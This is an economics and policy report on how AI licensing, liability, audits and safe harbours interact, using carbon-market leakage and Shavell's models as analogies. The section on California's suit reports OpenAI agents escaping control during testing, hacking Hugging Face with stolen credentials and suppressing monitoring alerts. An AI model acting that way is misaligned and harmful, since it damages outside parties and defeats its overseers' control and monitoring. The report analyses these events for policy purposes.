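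Support for renewables reduces the demand for fossil power. New wind and solar plants cost almost nothing to run, so they lower the wholesale price of electricity. Coal and gas plants then run less, both at home and in neighbouring countries that trade power with the home country. Leakage is negative because the neighbours' emissions fall too. If all producers are equally clean and respond equally to price, leakage in the model is L = −m/(1 − m), where m is the neighbours' share of the market. A share of one fifth gives leakage of −25 percent. Energy efficiency should have the same effect, since it also reduces the demand for fossil power, although Perino and colleagues know of no estimates for it.

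Their model assumes perfect competition, in which no producer is large enough to influence the price. They expect market power to reduce leakage without changing its sign.

### How the European reserve weakened the waterbed effect

A full waterbed effect requires a supply of permits that does not respond when demand falls. Let *d* be the number of extra permits that companies want when the price drops by €1, and *s* the number that the system withdraws in response to the same drop. Then

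W = d / (d + s).

Under a fixed cap, *s* is zero, so W is 1. If *s* equals *d*, W is one half. Under a carbon tax, W is 0 because the price does not fall when demand does. Many trading systems lie between these extremes. California and Québec, for example, run a joint market with a minimum and a maximum price, and Perino and colleagues put its expected waterbed effect at 0.17.

The EU instead chose a mechanism that responds to the number of unused permits. The Market Stability Reserve began operating in 2019, after a reform in 2018 that allowed it to cancel permits. Each year the European Commission counts the surplus, meaning the permits that companies hold and have not yet used. The rules in force for 2026 are as follows:

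- If the surplus is above 1,096 million, the Commission holds back 24 percent of it from the next auctions and puts those permits in the reserve.
- If it is between 833 million and 1,096 million, the reserve takes in everything above 833 million.
- If it is below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million permits for auction.
- Permits in the reserve above a limit of 400 million become invalid.

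When a country closes a coal plant, the unused permits add to the surplus, so the reserve takes in more permits. Permits above the reserve's limit never return to the market. If the reserve takes in 24 percent of the surplus each round, a million extra unused permits would reduce the next round of auctions by 240,000 permits, the following round by 24 percent of the remaining 760,000, and so on.

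The waterbed effect returns gradually as fewer rounds of withdrawals remain. Once the surplus falls below 833 million permits, the reserve stops taking them in, and any permit that a later policy saves stays in the market for someone else to use. Perino and colleagues assumed that this would happen in 2030 and that the intake rate would drop to 12 percent, as the 2018 rules provided. A permit saved in 2025 would then go through five rounds of withdrawals, leaving 0.88⁵, or 53 percent, in the market. A permit saved in 2020 would go through more rounds, some at the higher rate, leaving 21 percent. From 2030, 100 percent would remain. Under these assumptions, R for German renewable support falls from 1.19 in 2020 to 0.71 in 2025 and then to zero, with no change in the policy itself. Announcing a policy years in advance can alter these figures.

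The estimate for 2025 is out of date because the EU later kept the 24 percent rate and added the middle band. The surplus at the end of 2025 was 1,023 million permits. According to Carbon Pulse's *EU's Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026), this was the first time the surplus had fallen below a key threshold, and the reserve will take in 85 million fewer permits than the year before. In the middle band, however, each extra unused permit increases the intake by one full permit. Perino and colleagues had worked out that under this rule the system would respond like a carbon tax until the surplus fell below 833 million.

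Bruninx and Ovaere found that the response could be even stronger. The reserve takes in permits from September to August, but the Commission counts the surplus at the end of December, when only a third of the intake is complete. The reserve therefore responds to part of the same surplus twice. In their simulations, a policy that saved one permit could lead directly to the cancellation of up to 1.67 permits, which makes W negative. This effect is temporary, results from the accounting rules, and depends on how many years the surplus stays in the middle band.

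In its 2026 brief *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve*, the Dutch research consultancy CE Delft expects the reserve to keep taking in permits until around 2030 and to start releasing them from about 2035. The date when intake stops matters to national governments because the same coal closure could be very effective in 2027 and almost useless in 2032. That date is hard to predict, and Perino and colleagues cite earlier estimates ranging from 2022 to the late 2030s.

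In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits. The reserve would then only store the permits that national policies saved and release them later. *Prospects for European carbon pricing and CBAMs* (2026), a presentation from the Energy Policy Research Group at Cambridge, estimated that the waterbed effect had been between zero and about 40 percent since 2018 and would return to 100 percent under the proposal. But the extra emissions would come late. In one scenario from Sandbag's *EU ETS Reform* (2026), the reserve releases no permits until 2037.

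The EU's governments and Parliament agreed on 20 October to a compromise that keeps cancellation but raises the limit from 400 million to 700 million permits, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 24 November, according to Szombathy's *Reform von CO₂-Emissionshandel* (2026), but the Council, where the governments sit, still had to adopt it formally.

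By the Commission's figures, the reserve will hold about 647 million permits on 1 January 2027. Of these, 247 million would be cancelled under the old limit and none under the new one. But the Commission has already scheduled additions that would bring the reserve to about 774 million by the end of August 2027, so cancellation should resume at the start of 2028. If so, a permit that a national policy saves in 2026 will probably still be cancelled, but later than under the old limit.

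### Fixed quantities in AI

A waterbed effect requires a total that stays fixed when one user cuts back and lets another user take up the unused share. No AI law caps the total amount of risk, so a licence that makes one developer's model safer does not give other developers an allowance to make theirs more dangerous. The effect could arise if governments agreed to limit the world's training compute and let developers trade shares of it. A legal average can have a similar effect, as with state car standards that sit within a federal average, but current AI laws do not set averages either.

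However, some of the things that AI development depends on are fixed for a while, and of these, chips are the most like a permit. If a regulator refuses a licence for a training run that would have used 50,000 rented chips for three months, the cloud company will rent them to someone else, at a lower price if necessary, or the developer may keep them to run models that it already sells. New chip factories take years to build, so in the short run *s* in the formula above is small and W, measured in chips, is close to 1. Over a longer period, lower demand would lead manufacturers to build less and W would fall, whereas in Europe's carbon market the effect is due to grow stronger with time.

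But a count of chips is a poor measure of risk. The danger from a chip depends almost entirely on how it is used, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. If each chip carries a risk of r₁ in the blocked training run and r₂ in its next use, the share of the risk reduction that disappears is W × r₂/r₁. Suppose W is 1. If the chips go to a weather-forecasting company, r₂ is close to zero and the licence decision keeps nearly all its benefit. If they go to a developer that wants to train a similar model with half the safeguards, r₂ could exceed r₁, and the decision would then increase risk. Chips also differ from permits in that unused computing time cannot be saved for later.

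Qualified auditors' time is also limited, so a rule that requires new audits can take protection away from another part of the system. Several companies already have a reason to look for the same auditors at once, because the White House task force set frontier developers a deadline of 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors. As an invented example, suppose that audits of the largest developers remove 30 units of risk, and that a state then requires audits of many smaller companies. If a third of the auditors' time moves to the smaller companies, the original audits might remove only 20 units and the new ones 4. Together the two rules would remove 24 units, less than the first rule alone, which counts as undermining. The problem should ease as more people train as auditors. In the meantime, a government can limit it by requiring audits only where they are likely to find something important.

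### Why leakage is usually the better comparison

Leakage can happen whenever customers or developers can go elsewhere, even without a cap or a permit, and many in AI can. If a safety rule leads a company to withdraw a feature, some of its users will look for the same feature in a competitor's model, at home or abroad.

With no cap, W is 0 and R is 1 − L. Suppose a developer starts refusing a type of request that used to cause 100 units of harm. If 40 percent of those requests move to another model and cause 1.5 times as much harm there, L is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and total harm falls by 40. If they cause three times as much harm, perhaps because the other developer does no monitoring, L is 1.2 and total harm rises by 20. A rule that covers only the most careful developers is the most exposed to this problem, for the same reason that a carbon price floor works badly in a clean country with dirty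 neighbours.

The formula for electricity suggests that leakage should be high where competitors already have a large share of the market, users are unwilling to do without the service, and competitors can expand quickly. The formula assumes perfect competition, so it is only a rough guide to an industry with a few large developers. A software company can take on new customers much faster than a country can build power stations, which suggests high leakage, but it needs chips to serve them. A chip shortage may therefore limit leakage between developers in the short run, though it also means that someone else will use any chips that a rule frees.

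Leakage can also be negative, meaning that a policy brings further gains elsewhere. When a state law makes a model safer for users outside the state too, the total benefit is larger than the local one, as with German support for renewable energy. Whether leakage is positive or negative may depend on how the company responds. Fixing the model for everyone spreads the benefit, while withdrawing it from one market may lead users there to turn to something worse.

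Governments can influence which of these happens by acting on demand. For instance, a public health service could buy only models that have passed an audit, whether foreign or domestic, so that no developer would gain customers by skipping the audit. Perino and colleagues find that a carbon tax on what people consume has the same advantage over one on what domestic companies produce. Subsidies for safer models might also draw customers away from riskier ones in other countries, although cheaper models could increase total use and offset part of the gain.

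Nobody has estimated L for an AI safety rule, so these are predictions by analogy. Researchers could test them in the way they detected leakage from the Dutch flight tax, which was visible because airports on both sides of the border counted their passengers. For AI, they would need figures on how people use competing models before and after one developer introduces a restriction, and a measure of how often each model causes harm. Developers and cloud companies already have much of the usage data, and a regulator could require them to share it. The harm data would be much harder to get, and without it researchers could see where users had gone but not whether the move had made anyone less safe.

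## Liability alongside licences and safety standards

Leakage and the waterbed effect both involve activity moving from one company or country to another. A licence and a liability rule can also affect each other inside a single company, because both influence how much it spends on safety. Most of what economists know about this interaction comes from formal models of accident law rather than measurement.

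### Shavell's model

The usual starting point is *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), by a Harvard law professor, which appeared in a journal in 1984. Companies in the model carry out a risky activity and can spend money on care, *x*, to make an accident less likely. The probability of an accident is p(x), and each extra dollar of care lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*, which differs between companies. Society wants to minimise the sum of care and expected harm:

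x + p(x)·h

The care that achieves this, x*(h), rises with *h*. A company that could do more harm should spend more to prevent it.

Under liability alone, each company knows its own *h*, but two things reduce what it expects to pay for an accident. Victims sue with probability *q*, which may be well below 1 if the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. And a company with assets *y* cannot pay more than *y*. It therefore minimises

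x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

and takes the care that would be right for a harm of q·min(h, y). If its potential harm exceeds its assets, the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it is unable to pay for the whole of the harm it might cause. With assets of $1 million, it takes the same care whether an accident would cost $2 million or $2 billion.

Under regulation alone, a company must meet a standard of care to operate, so the standard works as a licence condition and binds even companies with few assets. The regulator knows how harm varies across the industry but not how risky each company is, so it sets one standard for all. The best single standard is the level of care that suits the average harm. Low-risk companies then spend too much on care and high-risk companies too little.

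When both instruments apply, a company compares the standard *s* with the care that liability would lead it to take, x_L(h), and chooses whichever is higher:

care = max{s, x_L(h)}

Each company responds to either liability or the safety standard, whichever calls for more care. If either alone would lead a company to spend $80 on care, it would still spend $80 under both, so the two are substitutes. Using both can still be worthwhile because they affect different companies. Liability leads high-risk companies to take more care than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard to suit the remaining low-risk ones.

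### The worked example

In Shavell's numerical example, a company that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so every extra $10 cuts the chance of an accident by about 63 percent. The harm a company could cause, h, is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000. The ideal spending on care is 10·ln(0.1h). For the average harm of $55,000, this is $86.12, which is the best standard if the regulator acts alone.

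The table gives Shavell's best standard for three strengths of liability. The average cost per company, which is the cost of care plus expected harm, comes from the same formulas. If every company took ideal care, the average would be $94.62.

| Assets and chance of suit | Best standard with liability | Cost: liability alone | Cost: $86.12 standard alone | Cost: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, 90% | $70 | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 |
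| $70,000, 65% | $76 | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 |
| $60,000, 50% | $86.12 | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 |

(Shavell ranks liability alone ahead of the standard alone in the middle case, but the formulas put it about five cents behind.)

In the first case, liability already leads most companies to spend more than $70. The standard affects only those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and $70 is roughly the ideal care for the average company in that group. With somewhat weaker liability, the standard has to cover companies with harms of up to about $31,000, so it rises to $76. In the last case, even the most dangerous company would spend only about $80 under liability alone, so the $86.12 standard binds every company and makes liability redundant.

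When liability is weak, it adds nothing to a safety standard, which has to prevent harm on its own. Effective liability allows a lower standard, and if victims always sue and companies can always pay, the standard is unnecessary.

Combining liability with a safety standard saves very little in this example. Adding the $70 standard to strong liability saves about a tenth of a cent per company, and in the middle case using both saves about eight cents compared with the better one alone. Shavell leaves administrative costs out of the model, and almost any real inspection would cost more than these savings. The example is more useful for judging how strict a standard should be than for deciding whether to have both instruments.

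Overestimating liability is much more expensive. Suppose the regulator sets the $70 standard because it expects strong liability, but liability turns out to be as weak as in the last case. Expected harm then averages about $22 per company instead of the planned $11. The $86.12 standard would have kept it at $10.

### Uncertain courts, unequal wealth and partial compensation

In Shavell's model, companies pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) instead studies negligence, under which a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. The company has to guess how much care the court will require. If it is fairly sure, a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing, so it tends to take more care than is ideal. If it is very unsure, extra care hardly changes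 its chance of losing, so it tends to take too little.

A safety standard helps in the second situation if no court will accept less care than the regulator does. Suppose a developer thinks a court might demand 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 hours of testing, all equally likely. Testing for 80 hours instead of 60 cuts its chance of losing in court from 40 to 20 percent. If a regulator now requires at least 50 hours, the developer can rule out 20 and 40, and the same increase cuts the chance from 67 to 33 percent. The standard therefore gives the developer more reason to test for 80 hours, even though it requires only 50.

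In this model, a safety standard can strengthen liability even for companies that already exceed the standard, which cannot happen in Shavell's model. But a standard always raises care, so it makes things worse if companies were already spending too much on care. Where a standard helps, it should usually be set below the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit leads companies to do more than it requires. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology whose legal standard of care is very uncertain. The same seems true of AI, which is an argument for using both liability and safety standards.

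Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds both arguments unsatisfactory. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, a standard alone could produce ideal care, so it is unclear why anyone would keep liability. Shavell's result depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. If only 65 percent of victims sue, a court could multiply damages by 1/0.65, or about 1.5, and restore the incentive to take care for companies that can afford to pay. Schmitz proves that if courts make this correction and all companies have equal assets, using both instruments never helps. Liability produces ideal care from every company that can pay, and a standard strict enough to affect the others would bind every company.

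The case for using both liability and a safety standard returns when some companies are rich and others poor, because the standard can control the poor ones while liability controls the rich ones. A regulator who could vary the standard by wealth would apply it only to the poor companies. AI laws tend to do the opposite, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve important duties for large developers. This may be justified, because the companies that can afford the largest training runs probably build the most dangerous models, whereas Schmitz assumes that wealth has no bearing on how much harm a company might do. What matters is a company's assets relative to that harm, so even a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may count as poor.

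Liability and regulation interact most strongly when damages cover only part of the harm. In *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019) consider victims who can change their own exposure to a risk and whom a court cannot fully compensate, for instance because they have died. They find that regulation can make a higher negligence standard workable. In an invented example of how this could happen, a court demands care costing 60 and makes a negligent company pay half of the harm.

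| Spending on care | Expected harm | Expected damages | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 35 | 65 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

Under liability alone, the company's cheapest choice is to take no care and pay the damages, so harm stays at 100. A licence that requires spending of 30 lowers harm to 70. With both policies, the licence rules out taking no care, and the company spends more than the licence requires because this brings its total cost to 60 instead of 65. Harm then falls to 20. The two policies together reduce harm by 80, which is 50 more than the sum of their separate reductions (0 for liability and 30 for the licence), so the interaction is +50.

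Limited assets or difficulties of proof could reduce damages in the same way, so a modest licence condition might strengthen liability for AI developers too. This depends heavily on the negligence rule. If the company also had to pay half of the remaining harm after spending 60, its total cost would be 70, and it would spend only 30 instead.

### Which AI harms fit the model

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases the choice between liability and regulation on who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm they cause, whether victims will sue and what each system costs to run. Nobody has estimated these factors for AI developers, so the placement below is a judgement.

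| Kind of harm | Position in the model | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A known person or business suffers a traceable loss | Suit likely, assets sufficient | Rely mainly on liability, with a low standard |
| Many people lose a little, or nobody knows which model was involved | Suit unlikely | Rely mainly on a standard |
| A catastrophe costs far more than the developer owns | Assets too small | Set the standard as if liability did not exist |
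| Neither side recognises the danger | Outside the model | Both instruments may be too weak |

The case for licensing is clearest for catastrophes. If a developer has $500 billion, liability gives it no more reason to prevent an accident costing $5 trillion than one costing $500 billion. By the formulas in Shavell's example, a company whose assets equal a tenth of the harm spends $23 less on care than it should, and expected harm is ten times the ideal level, even if victims are certain to sue. The real shortfall could be larger, because much of a developer's market value comes from expected future profits, which a catastrophe might destroy before victims collected anything. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the insured amount. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, also wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.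 Personal liability could worry an executive who would not be worried by the company's bankruptcy, but it would add little to the money available to victims.

Developers know more than regulators about their own models. This favours liability for ordinary harms, because the company can use knowledge that a uniform standard does not reflect. This knowledge helps much less with a catastrophe, because a company that knows the risk would still pay for only a fraction of the damage.

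Regulators may know things that developers do not, such as how criminals plan to use AI systems. Shavell extends the model to cover this by splitting the harm into two parts. One part, between $0 and $90,000, is known only to the company. The other, which may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, is the same for all companies and known only to the regulator. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best standard alongside liability is $0, $70 or $81 respectively. Companies do not know the second part of the harm, so they take too little care when it is high, and the regulator has to compensate with a stricter standard.

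This works only if someone knows the true risk. Suppose that companies and the regulator all believe accidents would do a tenth of their actual harm. The standard falls from $86 to $63, and expected harm under regulation alone rises from $10 to $100. Adding liability helps little, because companies choose their level of care from the same mistaken belief, so both that level and the standard are too low. Damages reflect actual harm, so companies would learn from the first accident, but that would be too late if the first accident were a catastrophe.

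The MONITOR Act's licensing regime and the developer liability in the draft SAFE AI Act could together create the combination that Shavell studied. Shavell's model implies that the approval standard should be lenient about harms that courts handle well and strict about catastrophes. A single standard covering both would be too strict for those harms or too lax for catastrophes.

### How a safety rule changes a lawsuit

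In practice, breaking a safety rule can make a victim's lawsuit much easier to win, although in Shavell's model the standard has no effect on the chance of winning. Under negligence per se, a court treats the breach of a safety law as proof of carelessness, or presumes carelessness unless the defendant can justify the breach. The victim still has to show that the breach caused the harm, and the law must have aimed to protect that kind of victim from that kind of harm. A duty to test a model before release could meet these conditions more easily than a duty to publish a safety plan, because failing to publish doesn't show that the testing was poor. Plaintiffs are already trying to use statutes in this area. The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) lists negligence under California's business code beside claims of defective design and failure to warn.

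The European Union has written a similar link into its revised Product Liability Directive. The directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so a victim does not have to prove carelessness but must normally prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. However, a court must presume the defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. It must also do so if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

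Such presumptions matter because an AI defect is hard to locate. An article in the National Law Review explains that traditional defect analysis looks for a specific piece of programming that produced the output, and developers may argue that there isn't one. The directive also allows a presumption of defect, causation or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim can show that the missing element is likely. In Shavell's terms, these rules raise *q*. Breaches of the EU AI Act's safety requirements should count as grounds for presuming a defect once those requirements apply, which would give companies a further reason to comply.

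However, the directive lets only individuals claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to private property and destroyed personal data. A company whose systems an AI agent had hacked would have to claim under another law. A developer can also usually escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence removes liability when both sides have misjudged the risk.

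Compliance with a safety rule can also weaken a victim's lawsuit. In American negligence law, compliance is usually only evidence of care, but legislators can make it a partial or complete defence, and some AI proposals would offer protection from lawsuits in return for audits. In Shavell's first case, with strong liability and a $70 standard, expected harm averages about $11 per company. If compliance halves the victims' chance of success, expected harm rises to about $22. If compliance is a complete defence, every company stops at the required $70, and expected harm is about $50. Strong liability with no standard would keep expected harm near $11, so a licence that carries a complete defence would make the public less safe than liability alone. This is undermining in the strict sense, and it results from the defence rather than the standard.

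There are respectable arguments for a defence. Companies may overspend on precautions if they fear that a court, judging with hindsight, will demand more than anyone could reasonably have expected, as Kolstad and colleagues found for some conditions. Companies can also plan more easily if they know that meeting the standard protects them from liability. In Shavell's example, a complete defence with the standard set at $86.12 holds expected harm to $10. A legislature that offers a complete defence should therefore set the standard at least as high as it would without liability. The US Supreme Court accepted something close to a complete defence for medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), holding that federal premarket approval blocks most state damages claims over a device's safety. AI regulators would find this approach difficult to imitate, since a standard that was adequate for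 last year's models may be too low for this year's.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. California already had a transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53, so the case is an early test of what liability can add to such a law.

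The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, fraudulent and unlawful business practices. Unlawful practices include breaches of other statutes, so the state could still rely on a breach of SB 53. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

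OpenAI does not deny the attack. The company announced it on 21 July and said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta called it one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). According to the complaint, the number comes from OpenAI's own admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which need not mean 80 attacks on outsiders. The main dispute is likely to be over foreseeability and OpenAI's public statements. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, said that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

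California wants civil penalties, an order changing OpenAI's practices, and the profits from practices it considers risky. It does not have to show that Hugging Face suffered a large loss or chose to sue, so the case partly avoids the low chance of a suit in Shavell's model. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would resemble a licence condition that applies to one company after an accident. The judge would have evidence about OpenAI in particular, which the regulator in Shavell's model lacks, but the order would not bind competitors with the same problem. A separate suit covers more companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

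A transparency statute can help a case like California's by putting developers' promises on record. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows penalties if they do not follow it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a February accusation that OpenAI broke the law when it released a coding model. The November complaint makes the related claim that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

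SB 53 may also have left a gap for liability to fill. As enacted in 2025, it treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though it also counts some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Even an alarming attack could therefore fall outside the reporting duty if it only broke into computers.

Liability may make companies less open. Boone reports that the complaint uses OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report from a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. Other developers may respond by publishing less. The state had also sought information directly through a subpoena, which the California Attorney General announced at the end of September in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). According to the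 complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to withhold information, though a court can order it to hand over evidence once the case is under way.

Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In early December the case was still at its first stage, with no reported ruling on any of the claims.

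## Audits as evidence and as a legal shield

California's case against OpenAI depends largely on what the company could have foreseen before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An audit can help answer such questions because it records warning signs before anything goes wrong. But some proposals would protect developers that pass an audit from certain lawsuits. Whether audits strengthen or weaken liability therefore depends on the legal consequences of passing one.

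### What a frontier audit would cover

The most detailed plan comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Besides checking a developer's safety claims, auditors would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at four areas of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the model
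- theft of models or user data
- social harms, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm

The audit would examine the whole company, not only its released products, because a model can do damage without reaching a customer. The July attack is an example, since OpenAI was still testing the agents.

The plan has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they get more internal access and assess the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so for now a regulator or judge has to consider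 that any company that passed an audit may have deceived the auditor.

Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and its software change, and they want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. If a law grants protection for a fixed period, that protection could outlast the evidence for it.

The paper relies on buyers and insurers to spread auditing, and its eight recommended next steps don't include a general legal duty to undergo an audit. Governments would require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strongest requirements in fields such as health and defence. They would also settle insurers' open questions about excluding AI risks, and require developers that sell to government to have explicit cover for those risks.

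### How audits help regulators, courts and insurers

A licensing regulator needs to know which models are dangerous. Suppose that ten models await approval and that two of them would each cause 50 units of harm. A regulator that can't tell which two are dangerous, and doesn't want to block eight useful models, approves all ten, so licensing alone prevents no harm. An audit alone identifies both dangerous models, but only one developer fixes the problem, which prevents 50 units. With both policies, the regulator also refuses the model that wasn't fixed, which prevents all 100 units, so the interaction is +50. This invented example shows why information is one of the more likely sources of reinforcement, since a regulator can make little use of its power to refuse models without evidence that they are dangerous.

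In court, an audit report can show what a developer knew and when. A company that received a warning in March will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident in July. The report can also help a careful defendant by showing that the company looked for the problem and acted on the findings.

However, the prospect of a lawsuit may make an audit less candid, as with incident reports. A company can ask for a narrow scope, prefer spoken findings to written ones, or commission the work through its lawyers and claim that it is confidential. Capital One took this last approach after a data breach, but in 2020 a US court ordered the bank to hand over the consultant's report. Rules that set the scope and require written findings would limit this problem, because the developer could no longer choose how much to put on record.

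Insurers need audits to set different prices for different companies. If one developer's expected annual claims are 20 and another's are 60, an insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge both about 40. The riskier developer then gains nothing by improving. With reliable audits, the insurer can charge 20 and 60, and the riskier developer can save up to 40 a year by becoming as safe as its rival.

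### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes using audits as a legal shield. A government would authorise private bodies to audit AI developers that opt in and to certify those that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for harm) over users' misuse of their models. This kind of conditional legal protection is called a safe harbour.

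If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ball would leave claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws in place, though legislators could add a subject such as algorithmic bias to the scheme if they also extended the liability protection to it. The scheme excludes robots, drones and self-driving cars. As worded, it also excludes harm that a model causes without any misuse by a user. The shield would probably not have helped OpenAI against California, because the company was running the agents itself and the state is relying partly on its Unfair Competition Law.

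Ball prefers private bodies because he expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly. Several of them could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would certify the company instead of each model, since developers now update models almost weekly.

The government would review certifiers periodically and could withdraw the authorisation of any that overlooked violations. A certifier could withdraw a developer's protection, and a developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose it even if the certifier did not act.

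A legislature could instead let certification create a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Courts would then assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. Victims must already prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the effect would depend on how much more evidence judges demanded.

Ball also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, but the safe harbours it recommends would protect auditors and good-faith safety researchers, not developers. Brundage and colleagues say these safe harbours should avoid creating a gap in liability.

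### When a safe harbour lowers safety

Suppose a developer's model would cause expected harm of 100, and the developer would have to pay for all of it. Spending 40 on care would reduce the harm by 60. The developer would then pay 80 in total, 40 for care and 40 for the remaining harm, instead of 100. It therefore takes care, and expected harm falls to 40.

Now suppose a new law fully protects any developer that passes an audit from liability. The audit and the care it requires cost 10 and remove 20 of the harm. The developer's bill drops from 80 to 10, but harm rises from 40 to 80. Care and harm together rise from 80 to 90 because the added harm exceeds the saving on care.

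The same safe harbour makes the public safer when liability is weaker. If the developer expects to pay for only half of any harm, spending 40 on care saves it just 30 in liability, so it takes no care and harm stays at 100. The lenient audit then reduces harm to 80. But if the developer expects to pay for more than two thirds of any harm, it would take care without the safe harbour, and the lenient safe harbour gives it a reason to stop taking that care.

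The last column of the table adds a strict audit, which requires the full 40 of care and charges a fee of 5.

| Share of harm the developer expects to pay | Harm with liability alone | Harm with a lenient safe harbour | Harm with a strict safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 50% | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 30% | 100 | 80 | 100 (developer declines) |
| 5% | 100 | 100 (developer declines) | 100 (developer declines) |

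The strict audit has the most effect in the second row. Liability alone fails there because the developer saves only half a unit for each unit of harm it prevents. Certification costs the developer 45 and cancels its entire expected liability of 50, so it is worth accepting. In the third row the expected liability is only 30, so the developer refuses the strict audit and would accept only the lenient one.

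A voluntary scheme can therefore require only what costs developers no more than the legal protection is worth to them. If legislators weaken liability in other ways, for instance by capping damages, they also lower the standard they can demand in return for a safe harbour. In this example, the audit would improve on full liability only if it removed more than 60 of the harm and cost the developer less than 80.

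A weaker shield doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose certification halves the damages a developer would expect to pay under full liability. Its total cost is 10 + 40 = 50 if it stops at the lenient standard and 45 + 20 = 65 if it takes the full 40 of care. It therefore stops at the lenient standard, and harm is 80, as it was with complete protection. A rebuttable presumption works better if victims can defeat it by showing that the developer skipped an affordable precaution, because then meeting the minimum no longer protects the company.

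All this assumes that someone can write a strict standard. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can yet write one for loss of control over AI systems, because developers' claims are too vague to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra wants investigators to produce much more evidence first. On that view, a certificate covering this risk would protect developers before anyone knew what it certified. The objection is weaker for user misuse, Ball's narrower subject, because an auditor can at least test whether a model helps with a fraud and whether the developer notices.

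### Lenient auditors and the evidence from Gujarat

Developers may shop for whichever certifier asks the least. Ball anticipates this race to the bottom, and his main answer is government oversight of the certifiers. How well that works depends on how much of a certifier's income comes from one client. Suppose a certifier's authorisation is worth $50 million in future profit. If a lenient pass earns it an extra $2 million, a 4 percent chance of losing the authorisation is enough to deter it. But if one developer provides half of the certifier's profit and would leave after a failed audit, failing that developer would cost the certifier $25 million, so the chance of losing the authorisation has to be above 50 percent. The second case is more realistic because there are only a few frontier developers.

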